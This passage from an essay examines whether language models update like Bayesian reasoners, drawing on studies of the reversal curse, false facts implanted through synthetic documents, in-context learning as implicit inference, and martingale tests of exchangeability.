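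Some changes are sudden and reversible, such as a switch between two tasks. A Bayesian with a hypothesis for each task would shift her probabilities when the task changed and shift them back when the first task returned, without losing what she knew about either. The rapid loss and recovery of refusals in LLaMA-2-7B-Chat looks a little like this. The biography results don't, because the new biographies concerned different people and so gave no reason to think that the old facts had changed. A random walk doesn't predict these results either. Without fresh evidence about an old fact, drift can only make the fact less certain, but the model's recall of the old facts collapsed and then partly recovered while it trained on the same new people.

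## Does fine-tuning on a fact change the beliefs that depend on it?

If a fact E entails F, then P(F | E) = 1, so anyone who conditionalizes on E becomes certain of F at the same time. Someone who learns that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother doesn't have to learn separately that he is her son, but language models often do. Whether this is a failure to conditionalize depends partly on what a training document is evidence for.

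### Content and occurrence

Suppose a model trains on a recipe page that gives 450°F as the standard temperature for baking a cake, when the real figure is about 350°F. The evidence could be that 450°F is standard, or only that a page in the data gives this figure. Conditionalizing on the claim that 450°F is standard raises it to probability 1, along with everything it entails, such as that an oven limited to 400°F can't bake cakes at the standard temperature.

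Conditionalizing on the claim's occurrence in a text has a much smaller effect. Suppose the claim starts with a probability of 0.01, and a recipe page would give this figure with probability 0.2 if the claim were true and 0.01 if it were false. Seeing the page multiplies the odds by 20 and raises the probability to 0.17. A second, independent page would raise it to 0.80, but a copy of the first would leave it at 0.17. A fact-checker's page that calls the figure a myth should lower it, even though that page also contains the words "cake" and "450°F".

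Next-token prediction is more naturally read as learning that a text occurred than as learning that it is true. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Reversal Curse* that training teaches language models to predict what people would write, not what is true. *Are language models rational?* (2024) goes further, arguing that Bayesian updating doesn't yet apply to language models because they lack perception and it is unclear what their evidence would be. That seems too strong. Wu describes a text corpus as providing report-mediated evidence, and a reasoner who only reads reports can still conditionalize on the reports' existence.

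If fine-tuning on a page means conditioning on the page having been written, and not on its claims being true, a model can train on one false page and still give its claims a low probability without violating conditionalization. But its probabilities for the consequences of those claims should change somewhat. People who write "A is B" often write "B is A" as well, so training on the first sentence should make the second more probable.

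### The reversal curse

Berglund and colleagues tested this with invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". They fine-tuned GPT-3 models on 30 facts with the name first and 30 with the description first, each in 30 paraphrases that kept the order. The data also included 30 facts in both orders, so that the models could learn that such statements are reversible. The largest model, with 175 billion weights, then answered new questions with these accuracies:

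| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

A model with zero accuracy could still have shifted slightly toward the correct name, so Berglund and colleagues compared the log-probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the data. If training had made the correct name ten times as probable as a random one, the difference would be 2.3. Across 12 training runs, it ranged from −0.99 to +0.28 and was never statistically significant. Training on "A is B" therefore had no detectable effect on the probability of "B is A". Conditionalization would have raised that probability, whether the evidence is the content of the sentence or its occurrence in the training data.

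Fine-tuned models still could not get from "A is B" to "B is A" when the dataset was expanded to 40,000 examples or when a Llama model was used. Models could reverse the fact when it was in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues tentatively attribute the failure after fine-tuning to the gradient from "A is B", which depends on how well the model predicts B after A. The gradient can therefore add information about B to the model's representation of A without adding anything about A to its representation of B.

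They also tested GPT-4 on real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence because nobody outside OpenAI knows whether GPT-4's training text stated each relationship in one direction or both.

Later studies trace the curse to left-to-right training on facts stated in one order:

- *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on a reversal task for GLM, a model that learns by filling in blanks, and 0% for Llama.
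- Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping names and similar phrases intact, and got far better results on reversal tasks.
- *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) concludes from controlled experiments that models do understand inverse relations, and that training on both orders makes forward and reverse accuracy nearly identical.

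*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that swapping two terms isn't always valid ("every dog is an animal" does not support "every animal is a dog"), so a model that reversed every statement would also make mistakes. Where the reversal is valid, both orders express the same proposition, so a Bayesian who conditionalizes on the content needs none of these remedies.

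### The same facts in the weights and in the prompt

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on a dataset with putting the same dataset in its prompt (or a one-eighth sample, for the largest datasets). On Berglund and colleagues' celebrities, the model with the facts in its prompt reversed them almost perfectly. The fine-tuned model scored close to zero at picking the right name out of four, where guessing would score 25%. It always preferred names that had come last in its training sentences, whatever the description. The model had learned from occurrence in a crude way, picking up which names tend to end a sentence and applying that to people it had other information about.

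The other datasets used nonsense words so that earlier knowledge couldn't help. In one, the model saw "femp are more dangerous than glon" and had to judge whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. Prompting still worked better than fine-tuning, but by a smaller margin. In another, the model saw "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon" and had to infer that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuning did better than chance on these syllogisms, and prompting did much better than fine-tuning.

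The richest dataset was a disguised version of a real hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects. On this dataset, fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that related facts helped. For example, a model that has read "birds include eagles" and "eagles have wings" can associate eagles with birds without reversing either statement. Both methods performed poorly when training gave only a category's parent and the model had to infer the rest.

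To fix this, they had a model read the training data in its prompt and write out rephrasings, reversals and further consequences, which they added to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning then often did better than putting the data in the prompt. The extra text would be useless to a Bayesian who had learned the content, because if E entails F then P(H | E and F) = P(H | E). The improvement therefore came from consequences that the model had failed to draw during ordinary fine-tuning. The experiments used a single model that is now old. The nonsense words may also have hurt its performance in context, so the real gap could be larger.

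### Facts implanted with synthetic documents

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, studied false facts on a much larger scale. They used 24 facts, ranging from plausible news to an inverse-cube law of gravity. For each one, they started from a detailed description of a world in which it was true and had a language model write 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents set in that world. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

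The implanted beliefs affected answers on surprisingly distant topics. A model that had learned the 450°F figure used it when writing code for a smart oven, discussing safety in commercial bakeries and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The model with the implanted belief about gravity changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

The documents account for part of this generalization, though. Each description of a false world spelled out implications of the fact, and Slocum and colleagues found that the diversity of the documents was a key reason for the broad generalization. The model may have been trained directly on many of the consequences instead of deriving them, much as Lampinen and colleagues' model was after they augmented its data. The 40,000 documents also all came from one description, so a reader who knew this would count them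 as roughly one report, but the training loss doesn't discount them this way.

Implantation worked worst for the most absurd claims, as a Bayesian would expect. Evidence that multiplies the odds by 1000 raises a probability of 0.1 to 0.99, but a probability of one in a million only to one in a thousand. However, the gravity model did not consistently give the inverse-cube law a low probability. It used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it. A request to find errors is some evidence that the text has errors, but hardly enough to justify switching from relying on the law to rejecting it.

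Putting a false fact in the prompt produced nearly the opposite pattern. With a persuasive system prompt, the model used the fact in related tasks, but often abandoned it when a second model argued against it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) combined prompting with fine-tuning by training models on documents that treat any facts in a tagged part of the prompt as true. This worked better than prompting alone, but the models were still more likely to abandon the facts under repeated challenge than models trained on synthetic documents.

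Conditionalization does not require a belief to persist, however. A claim in a prompt is one report and a good counterargument is further evidence, so a model can be correct to abandon the claim. The fine-tuned models' behavior is harder to defend, because they mostly kept their false beliefs through four turns in which the other model pointed out contradictions.

If training documents label a statement as false, a Bayesian would lower its probability, as with the fact-checker's page, while a learner that only associates words would raise it. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that models settle conflicts in their training data by favouring claims that appear more often or sources that look trustworthy. If frequency dominates, each debunking could strengthen a model's belief in the debunked claim. In their own experiments, Slocum and colleagues told the model after training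 that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. This lowered belief in the implanted facts only slightly. A label inside each document is a different test, since the model could learn the label along with the claim.

### Training on one's own inferences

The best case for the other side comes from *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (Betz and Richardson, 2023). They trained 60 small models from scratch on an artificial language in which every sentence places one of 200 objects before or after another. Fifteen simulated authors, each with consistent beliefs, wrote the 100,000 texts for each model. Betz and Richardson measured a model's degree of belief in "a is before b" as the probability it gave to "before" when that word was hidden.

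After this first training, the models' beliefs were often incoherent. *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium* explains this as the result of a kind of voting, in which a model's confidence in each sentence follows the share of texts that assert it. Suppose three authors put three objects in the orders abc, bca and cab. Two of the three place a before b, two place b before c, and two place c before a, but these three claims cannot all be true.

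Betz and Richardson then made each model train on its own inferences. The model wrote texts starting from its strongest beliefs, then trained on sentences from the best-scoring texts, mixed with some of the original data. After 300 steps, they introduced a sentence E that contradicted something all the authors had agreed on. In the main version, a fifth of the model's writing prompts now contained E.

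Their test of conditionalization is unusually direct. Before introducing E as evidence, they recorded the model's belief in other sentences with E placed before them. Afterwards, they measured its belief in the same sentences without E and computed the KL divergence between the new beliefs and the earlier ones. The benchmark is thus the model's own in-context response to the same evidence.

The models came to believe E fully, and their other beliefs moved towards what they had earlier believed conditional on E. But a substantial gap remained, and the conditional beliefs also changed, when under conditionalization they should stay fixed. Betz and Richardson call the models "at most, noisy Bayesian agents". The results were much worse without self-training. Models that trained on E alone became incoherent, and models that trained on E with a fixed set of their old beliefs ended up with almost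 no information about anything.

One of their measures is too strict. It requires the probability of "a is before c" to be at least the product of the probabilities of "a is before b" and "b is before c". A reasoner who gives the three authors above equal credence assigns these sentences 1/3, 2/3 and 2/3. Since 1/3 is less than 4/9, she fails the test even though she is coherent. The failures without self-training don't depend on this measure, since results on the other tests of coherence also got worse.

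A larger worry is that the procedure partly builds in the result. When E is in the writing prompt, the model's texts reflect its in-context response to E, and training copies that response into the weights. This can't be the whole explanation, because adding E to the texts only after the model had written them worked about as well. Still, both versions train the model on its own written-out beliefs, and training on the evidence sentence alone does not change the beliefs that depend on it. That agrees with what Lampinen and colleagues found in a much larger model, so the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

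### Update or retrieval?

The models may learn the consequences but fail to find them when asked. The previous section's biography experiments showed that a model can stop answering questions about facts that are still in its weights. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) make a broader case in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They count a fact as encoded if a model can supply it when given the original passage up to where the fact appears, and as known if the model can answer differently worded questions about it in both directions.

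GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but could not recall 25% to 33% of them without reasoning. Across the models tested, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had encoded but could not recall directly. Reverse questions were harder than direct ones when the model had to produce the answer, but no harder when the questions were multiple choice.

The model may get the multiple-choice questions right by working out the reverse fact as it answers, without having stored it. Calderon and colleagues give the example of the band Oasis, which played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. If "Oasis" is among the options, the model can go from the band to the club, the direction it learned, and check whether they match. A model that reasons before answering can do the same by listing bands.

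Difficulty with retrieval does not fully explain the failure in the controlled experiments. Berglund and colleagues also measured the probability the model gave to the correct name, without requiring it to produce the name, and found that it was no higher than for a random name. Wikipedia facts may also appear in the opposite order elsewhere in the training data, whereas the invented facts did not. If a model's beliefs are its next-token probabilities, as in the single-model claim, the update itself failed.

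The gravity model, by contrast, evidently had both laws available, and the question determined which one it used. This looks like retrieval, whereas conditionalization would have lowered the old law's probability by exactly as much as it raised the new law's, for every question. For the less absurd facts, more search was not enough to recover the old belief. Slocum and colleagues implanted six facts in a reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, and found that letting it think for up to about 1200 tokens made almost no difference to its false beliefs.

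One could instead define a model's beliefs as whatever it concludes after enough reasoning. Many reversal failures would then disappear, but only where the model can recall the relevant fact. A model that has learned only the forward direction, from composer to piece, must think of the composer's name before it can work out who composed an obscure piece. It could try every name in a set of 30 invented celebrities, but to find the right one among all the composers in its training data, it would need a link from the piece to the name, which the training did not create.

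## Why might in-context learning be Bayesian?

A model with a fact in its prompt usually infers consequences that a model fine-tuned on the same fact misses. This may be partly because training works to reduce log loss. If the training text comes from a mixture of sources, the predictor with the lowest expected log loss conditionalizes on its context.

### What next-token training rewards

Suppose a computer generates each training sequence by drawing a task θ, such as the bias of a coin, from a distribution π, then generating tokens with probabilities that depend on θ. At each position, the network receives only the tokens so far, c, and not θ. It outputs a probability q(y | c) for each possible next token y.

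Let p(y | c) be the proportion of sequences beginning with c that continue with y. By the definition of conditional probability,

p(y | c) = ∫ p(y | c, θ) p(c | θ) π(θ) dθ / ∫ p(c | θ) π(θ) dθ = ∫ p(y | c, θ) p(θ | c) dθ

The last expression averages the tasks' predictions, weighting each by its task's posterior probability. So p(y | c) is the posterior predictive, with π as the prior.

The network's expected log loss after c is

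−Σ p(y | c) log q(y | c) = −Σ p(y | c) log p(y | c) + D(p ‖ q)

The first term on the right does not depend on the network. The KL divergence is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the posterior predictive has the lowest expected loss. Any other predictor's extra loss is its average KL divergence from the posterior predictive.

For coins with uniformly distributed biases, 8 out of 12 sequences that begin with a particular ordering of seven heads and three tails continue with heads. A network that has learned this frequency gives the Bayesian answer, whether or not anything inside it represents the coin's bias. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) stress that the result concerns beliefs about tasks, not a posterior over the network's weights. The result supports the single-model claim described earlier.

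The proof identifies the best predictor but doesn't show that a trained network matches it. For a match, the network must have enough capacity to represent the posterior predictive, training must find it, and the prompts must come from the same mixture as the training sequences. To see why the last condition matters, suppose every training coin has a bias of either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal probability. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, both biases are still equally probable, so the Bayesian prediction is 0.5. But an even split occurs only about once in 60 billion sequences. A network that predicted heads with probability 0.99 in this case would raise its average loss at that position by less than 10^−10, so training would do almost nothing to correct it.

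### Documents with a hidden concept

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea to text. In the paper's model, each document has a hidden concept that governs how it moves from one kind of content to the next. A biography, for example, might go from name to nationality to occupation. Each concept is a hidden Markov model, in which a hidden state changes at random with probabilities that depend only on the current state, and each state emits a token. Because the training documents come from a mixture of concepts, a good predictor has to infer the concept from the text so far.

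A prompt made of worked examples differs from a normal document. One that lists Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian, then ends with Marie Curie's name, jumps from each nationality to a new name, which biographies rarely do. A Bayesian also treats these jumps as evidence, and they may favour the wrong concept.

Xie and colleagues prove that the most probable answer still becomes the best one as examples accumulate, provided that each example adds more evidence for the right concept than the unnatural joins can remove. Suppose each example raises the log odds of the right concept over a rival by 3, and each join lowers them by at most 2. After ten examples, the odds have risen by a factor of at least e^10, or about 22,000. If each join could lower the log odds by 4, more examples might make the answer worse. Longer examples help because they contain more evidence per join.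 When two concepts are too similar to satisfy the condition, their predictions are also similar, and the remaining error is roughly inversely proportional to the length of an example.

The proof also requires every transition between hidden states to be possible under the right concept. If biographies never jumped from a nationality to a new name, conditionalization would rule out the biography concept at the second example, and no later example could bring it back.

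This theorem shows that conditionalizing on an odd prompt can still give a good answer. It does not show that networks conditionalize, since Xie and colleagues assume that the network fits the training distribution exactly. The theorem also concerns only which answer is most probable, so it gives little evidence about whether the probabilities are right.

The experiments used five concepts and about 10 million tokens of artificial text. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. In-context learning failed when the training data had only one concept or when the prompts used concepts absent from training. Reordering four examples in a prompt changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

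The experiments also show that the training loss can be a poor guide to how well a model handles unusual prompts. On the version with a 50-token vocabulary, a 16-layer transformer had a validation loss of 1.33 and answered 85% of prompts correctly. An LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time into a fixed-size memory, had a slightly worse loss of 1.35 but answered 96% correctly.

Real language models handle instructions that match no single type of document. *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction* (2023) tries to explain this. In its account, the model infers a process built from reusable parts, as sentences are, instead of choosing one concept from a mixture. This is still Bayesian inference, but over a much richer set of hypotheses.

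### Gradient descent inside the network

On a different account, a transformer learns from examples in its prompt by running gradient descent on a small model that exists only in its activations, while its own weights stay fixed. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald et al., 2022) and *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* (Akyürek et al., 2022) show how to construct transformers that do this for linear regression.

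In linear regression, each output y is w · x plus noise, where w is an unknown vector. Starting from w = 0, one step of gradient descent on the squared error gives w = η Σ y_i x_i. The prediction for a new input x is then

η Σ y_i (x_i · x)

An attention layer, the part of a transformer that draws information from earlier tokens, can compute this sum. It compares the current position with each earlier one and adds up the contents of the earlier positions, weighting each by how well it matches the current position. In a simplified "linear" attention layer, the match can be x_i · x and the content y_i. Additional layers can carry out further steps.

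For a Gaussian prior, the gradient-descent and Bayesian accounts can give the same answer. If each component of w has prior mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise has variance σ², the posterior is Gaussian and its mean minimises

Σ (y_i − w · x_i)² + σ² |w|²

This is ridge regression, least squares with a penalty on large weights. If X holds the inputs as rows and **y** the outputs, the solution is

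ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀ**y**

The penalised error has a single minimum, so gradient descent that runs to convergence at a small enough learning rate also ends at ŵ.

For example, take a single weight, σ² = 0.25, and two examples in which inputs of 1 and 2 have outputs of 2 and 3. The posterior mean is 8/5.25, or about 1.52. Starting from zero, gradient descent on half the penalised error gets within 3% of this in five steps at a learning rate of 0.1, and reaches it exactly in one step at a rate of 1/5.25. But if the prompt contains only the first example, one step at that second rate gives 0.38, while the posterior mean is 1.6. One step at a fixed rate therefore matches conditionalization only for some prompts.

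The two accounts differ more when the prior changes. Suppose w can only be 1 or 2, with equal prior probability. The two examples are then about 7.4 times as likely if w is 2 as if w is 1, and the posterior mean is 1.88. Gradient descent on the ridge objective still gives 1.52. Under the Gaussian prior, Bayesian inference also gives a variance for the predicted output, which is 0.30 for an input of 1 and 5.0 for an input of 10, whereas gradient descent gives only the value of w. A network trained on squared error outputs only a mean, so we cannot detect this difference from its outputs.

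Conditionalization specifies the correct output, and gradient descent is one way to compute it, so a network could conditionalize by running gradient descent. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) proves a broader equivalence between several ways of adapting to context and kernel ridge regression. Kernel ridge regression is a nonlinear version of ridge regression, and its prediction is also the mean of a Gaussian posterior. The proof assumes squared loss, linear prediction heads and fixed features. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) cautions that showing that trained transformers use the proposed constructions takes more experiments.

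### Networks tested against a known posterior

Müller, Hollmann and colleagues turned the log-loss result into a practical method in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021). They trained prior-fitted networks on artificial datasets drawn from a chosen prior. The user puts a real dataset in the prompt, and the network approximates the posterior predictive in a single pass. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, describe TabPFN, a descendant of this method, as the state of the art on small tables of real data. That success shows that the prior is useful, but the posterior for real tables is unknown, so we can't compare the network's answers with it.

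Transformers trained on artificial tasks can behave like Bayesian learners in context. *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal, 2024) found Bayesian behaviour in regression, both within one family of functions and across several. *Universal priors* (2026) considers a learner who does not know which of 2, 5 or 10 candidate priors produced the data. The gap between the trained transformer's estimates and the exact Bayesian's was very small compared with the Bayesian's own regret. For sequences longer than those in training, the paper's theory assumes a tempered posterior instead of an ordinary one.

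Agarwal and colleagues call their tasks "Bayesian wind tunnels", because the correct posterior is known exactly and there are too many possible tasks to memorise. In one task, a random one-to-one pairing links 20 inputs to 20 outputs. After 12 pairs, the next output is equally likely to be any of the eight that remain. There are about 2.4 × 10^18 possible pairings, and training used 100,000 of them. On new inputs, the predictions of a transformer with 2.7 million weights had an average KL divergence of 0.0008 from the correct distribution, about a third of the divergence from predicting 7/10 instead of 8/12 in the coin example.

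The pairing task is fairly easy, since a network only has to cross off used outputs and spread the probability evenly over the rest. In a harder task, the network receives a description of a hidden Markov model with five states and has to track the state from noisy observations. The reported KL divergence was even smaller, 0.00011. Agarwal and colleagues also report a total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability of any event) of 0.018 on this task. The two figures cannot be averages over the same predictions, because a standard inequality would then limit the total variation distance to about 0.007. Both are small, but neither justifies calling the result "exact", as Agarwal and colleagues do.

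Architecture also matters. On a task that required recalling one of 16 pairs from the prompt, a transformer scored 100%, Mamba (a newer alternative to the transformer) scored 97.8%, and an LSTM scored 0.5%, roughly chance. All three had the same training objective, so the LSTM's failure illustrates the condition that a network must be able to represent and learn the best predictor.

### Choosing between kinds of hypothesis

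*Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) tests whether a network can also infer the kind of rule behind a sequence. Each sequence pairs 16 numbers either arbitrarily or by rotation, with equal probability. A rotation adds the same constant to every number and wraps around at 16. Suppose 2 maps to 5, and then 7 maps to 10. The rotation that fits the first pair must map 7 to 10, whereas an arbitrary pairing could map 7 to any of the 15 remaining numbers. The second pair therefore favours rotation by 15 to 1. A third consistent pair adds another factor of 14, which raises the probability of a rotation to 99.5%.

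A transformer with 2.8 million weights learned this, with an average error of 0.12 bits in the entropy of its predictions. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and a bit is 0.69 of the natural-logarithm units used so far. In the one training run that Dalal and colleagues describe, the network showed no sign of this ability for 80,000 steps before it suddenly appeared, so someone who stopped training earlier would have concluded that the network could not do it.

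The network failed completely when arbitrary symbols replaced the numbers and a header at the start of each sequence gave their order. The error rose to 1.28 bits, and a network more than 100 times larger did no better. Relabelling would not affect a Bayesian who can read the header. Networks did well when the arbitrary symbols had fixed meanings. They also succeeded when the meanings changed between sequences on a rule that needs no arithmetic, in which applying the pairing twice returns the original symbol. In further tests, a network trained only to read the header did so perfectly, so the failure came from combining the header with the arithmetic.

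Given these results, the claim that "the transformer conditionalizes" is too broad, even for networks trained for that purpose. Whether a network approximates the posterior depends on how the data present the hypotheses, as well as on the hypotheses and the evidence.

### Predictions outside the training mixture

A network could match the posterior on familiar sequences for many reasons, so its behaviour outside the training mixture is more informative. *Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) compares transformers with a Bayesian predictor that knows the family of training sources and the prior but not the particular source. Feder and Urbanke calculated how this predictor would behave in unfamiliar conditions, then tested the transformers there without further training.

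In one family, each of the 64 possible tokens stands for a pair of values that evolve independently. The test shuffled the token labels, so the values no longer evolved independently under the code the network had learned. A Bayesian who is certain of the old code cannot recover from this, however much of the sequence she sees. In another test, the rules governing both values changed after 256 tokens. Two other comparisons measured how much a network gained from a narrower prior over coins, and how much it gained from using the order of earlier tokens instead of only their frequencies.

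| Quantity, in bits | Bayesian predictor | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Saved over 256 tosses by knowing that the bias is 0.2 or 0.8 | 2.290 | 2.293 |
| Extra loss per token with shuffled labels, after 1024 tokens | 2.299 | 2.309 |
| Gain per token from the order of earlier tokens, after 64 tokens | 0.262 | 0.263 |

The match is most striking for the shuffled labels, because the transformer's error is almost exactly as large as that of a Bayesian with the wrong hypotheses. The change of rules is a weaker test. The Bayesian predicts that changing the rules for both values adds 0.345 bits of loss, twice as much as changing them for one, and the transformer's loss rose by 0.350 bits. But as Feder and Urbanke note, any predictor that treats the two values separately and in the same way will show this doubling.

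Capacity and training mattered here too. When the code was hidden and changed with every sequence, two-layer networks had an extra loss of about 0.14 bits after 1024 tokens, slightly more than the 0.124 bits of a Bayesian who ignores the pair structure. Eight-layer networks with more training reached 0.040 bits, compared with 0.038 for a Bayesian who knows that the structure exists.

### When the network has seen only some of the tasks

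A network's training tasks may be only a small sample of the tasks it later has to solve. Raventós and colleagues studied this case by training networks repeatedly on a fixed list of tasks and then testing them on new ones. Each task was a regression problem with a hidden vector w of eight numbers, drawn from a Gaussian, and each sequence contained 16 noisy examples. They varied the number of tasks on the list, M, and compared the networks with two Bayesians.

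One Bayesian knows the list, so her prior gives each of the M vectors probability 1/M. Her estimate is an average of the listed vectors, each weighted by

exp(−Σ (y_j − w · x_j)² / 2σ²)

The earlier example in which w could only be 1 or 2 is the case M = 2. The Bayesian whose prior includes only the listed vectors has the lowest possible training error, but she does poorly on new tasks because she gives every other vector probability zero. The Bayesian with the full Gaussian prior uses ridge regression. She does slightly worse on the listed tasks but has the lowest possible error on new ones.

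With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer behaved like the Bayesian predictor whose prior is limited to the list of training tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression, well before the list was long enough for the two predictors to give the same answers. Training on more sequences per task brought the network closer to the list-based predictor below a threshold between 2^14 and 2^15 tasks (16,384 and 32,768), but closer to ridge regression above it, even though the list-based predictor has a lower training loss.

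Raventós and colleagues tested two simple explanations. The network might have needed more training, but training a smaller network four times as long did not change its threshold. Or the network might have stored the listed vectors imprecisely. They modelled this with a Bayesian predictor whose prior replaces each listed vector with a small Gaussian cloud, and chose the cloud width that performed best on new tasks. The transformer still did better than this predictor on those tasks.

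More weight decay lowered the threshold, and larger networks raised it up to a point. The threshold grew roughly linearly with the number of dimensions, from about 2^14 at 8 dimensions to 2^16 at 32, whereas the number of vectors needed to cover the space grows exponentially. Raventós and colleagues suspect that some implicit bias in training keeps the network from relying on the list.

### Another prior, or no prior?

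The title of their paper calls this behaviour non-Bayesian, which is correct in the intended sense, relative to the distribution of training tasks. The log-loss theorem cannot explain the result, because the theorem predicts the list-based answer. But ridge regression gives the posterior mean under a Gaussian prior, so a network above the threshold predicts much as a Bayesian with that prior over task vectors would.

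The network's response to a prompt can resemble conditionalization, but the training that gave it this prior is harder to describe as Bayesian. With 2^15 tasks, the standard training run contains about 3900 sequences per task. By a rough calculation, someone who knew the list of tasks would have at least 7 bits less log loss per sequence than someone who knew only the Gaussian, or more than 27,000 bits less per task over the run. Specifying the eight numbers that define a task takes perhaps a hundred bits. A Bayesian who learned about the tasks from the training data would therefore come to favour the list, even with a strong initial preference for simple hypotheses, unless she had ruled out finite lists from the start.

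Allowing another prior could make the hypothesis untestable. By de Finetti's theorem, any exchangeable predictor is Bayesian for some prior, so someone who chooses the prior after seeing the predictions can always explain them. The hypothesis stays testable if researchers specify the prior in advance, as Feder and Urbanke did, or infer it from one set of behaviour and use it to predict another. The cloud-shaped prior failed, which shows that a specific alternative can be wrong.

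Aswadi and colleagues infer a model's prior by having it generate many long sequences from an empty prompt. If the model was trained on coin tosses, the proportion of heads in each sequence is approximately a draw from its prior over the coin's bias, because a coin's long-run frequency of heads equals its bias. Starting from a prompt that already contains some tosses gives draws from the posterior instead. Researchers can then check whether combining the prior with the likelihood yields that posterior. In their example, a transformer was trained on coins whose biases were drawn uniformly, and its inferred prior was close to uniform. When the prompt contained 5 heads and 27 tails, its inferred posterior was close to the correct one, which has a mean of 6/34, or about 0.18.

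Raventós and colleagues compared only average predictions, which leaves some doubt about which prior the network had. Two priors can imply the same expected output after a given prompt, even when one implies a single likely value and the other implies two well-separated values. Aswadi and colleagues ran a more demanding test by inferring the distribution over tasks itself, and the threshold still appeared. They also reproduced an earlier finding that, at intermediate task diversity, a network first resembles the Bayesian with the broad prior and later the one who knows the list. Anyone describing such a network's prior therefore has to specify the stage of training.

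The method recovers a prior only if the model's distribution over sequences is exchangeable, or has a similar symmetry for sequences in which each token depends on the one before. If a model's predictions drift as it generates more text, the proportion of heads reflects the drift as well as any belief about the coin.

### From purpose-trained networks to language models

A general language model differs from these networks in ways that affect each condition of the theorem. No one knows the mixture of tasks behind a large collection of text, so there is no agreed posterior to compare the model with. Feder and Urbanke argue that if the training data are not fresh draws from a stable family of sources, no such Bayesian predictor exists for the network to approximate, and the correspondence should fail.

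The prompts are also less typical of the training data. A wind-tunnel network is trained only on examples of its task, whereas Raventós and colleagues point out that large text collections contain very few passages that look like a prompt with worked examples. A model can therefore have an excellent average loss and still be far from Bayesian on such prompts, as with the evenly split coin tosses. Reinforcement learning can later move the model further from the posterior predictive for text, because it changes the training target. Size alone may not help, as the failed rotation experiments show. Dalal and colleagues estimate that leading language models are about 55 times less accurate on such tasks than their purpose-trained network, although they had access to only part of those models' output probabilities.

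Average agreement can also hide a failure to use some of the evidence. Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, trained a transformer on interleaved stretches of several time series. A label before each stretch shows which series is about to resume, and is enough to predict the next value. Once that value has appeared, it also identifies the series. The network learned to predict the second and later values of a resumed stretch well before it could use the label to predict the first. At that stage, its later predictions looked roughly Bayesian, but its first prediction did not use the label's decisive evidence. Separate circuits produced the two kinds of prediction. Daniels and colleagues found a similar gap between the first and second tokens of translations by OLMo, an openly available language model, at different stages of its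 training.

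## Do language models pass the martingale test?

Researchers have no agreed posterior to compare a general language model's predictions with, but they can still test whether those predictions are compatible with any prior. If a prompt contains independent draws from one source, a Bayesian model of those draws must be exchangeable. Exchangeability implies the martingale property, which researchers can easily check by letting the language model continue the prompt.

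### The property

Suppose a model has received the data z_1 to z_n. The martingale property requires it to give the next item the same distribution as any later item:

P(Z_(n+1) = z | z_1, ..., z_n) = P(Z_(n+k) = z | z_1, ..., z_n) for every k ≥ 1

The uniform-prior Bayesian who has seen seven heads in ten tosses predicts heads on toss 11 with probability 2/3. Her prediction for toss 12 depends on how toss 11 lands: 9/13 after a head and 8/13 after a tail. On average that is

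2/3 × 9/13 + 1/3 × 8/13 = 26/39 = 2/3

A martingale is a quantity whose expected future value equals its present value. Here that quantity is her prediction for the next toss.

Exchangeability implies the property because swapping items n+1 and n+k leaves the probability of the whole sequence unchanged. Summing over the other unseen items then shows that seeing z_1 to z_n and then z in position n+1 is as probable as seeing z_1 to z_n and then z in position n+k. Dividing both probabilities by the probability of z_1 to z_n gives the equation above.

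A model that fails the martingale test cannot be exchangeable, but a model can pass without being exchangeable. The earlier learner, which starts by predicting heads with probability 0.6 and moves a tenth of the way towards each outcome, is an example. Its prediction is a martingale, but it gives the sequence HHT a probability of 0.1244 and THH a probability of 0.1266, so it is not exchangeable.

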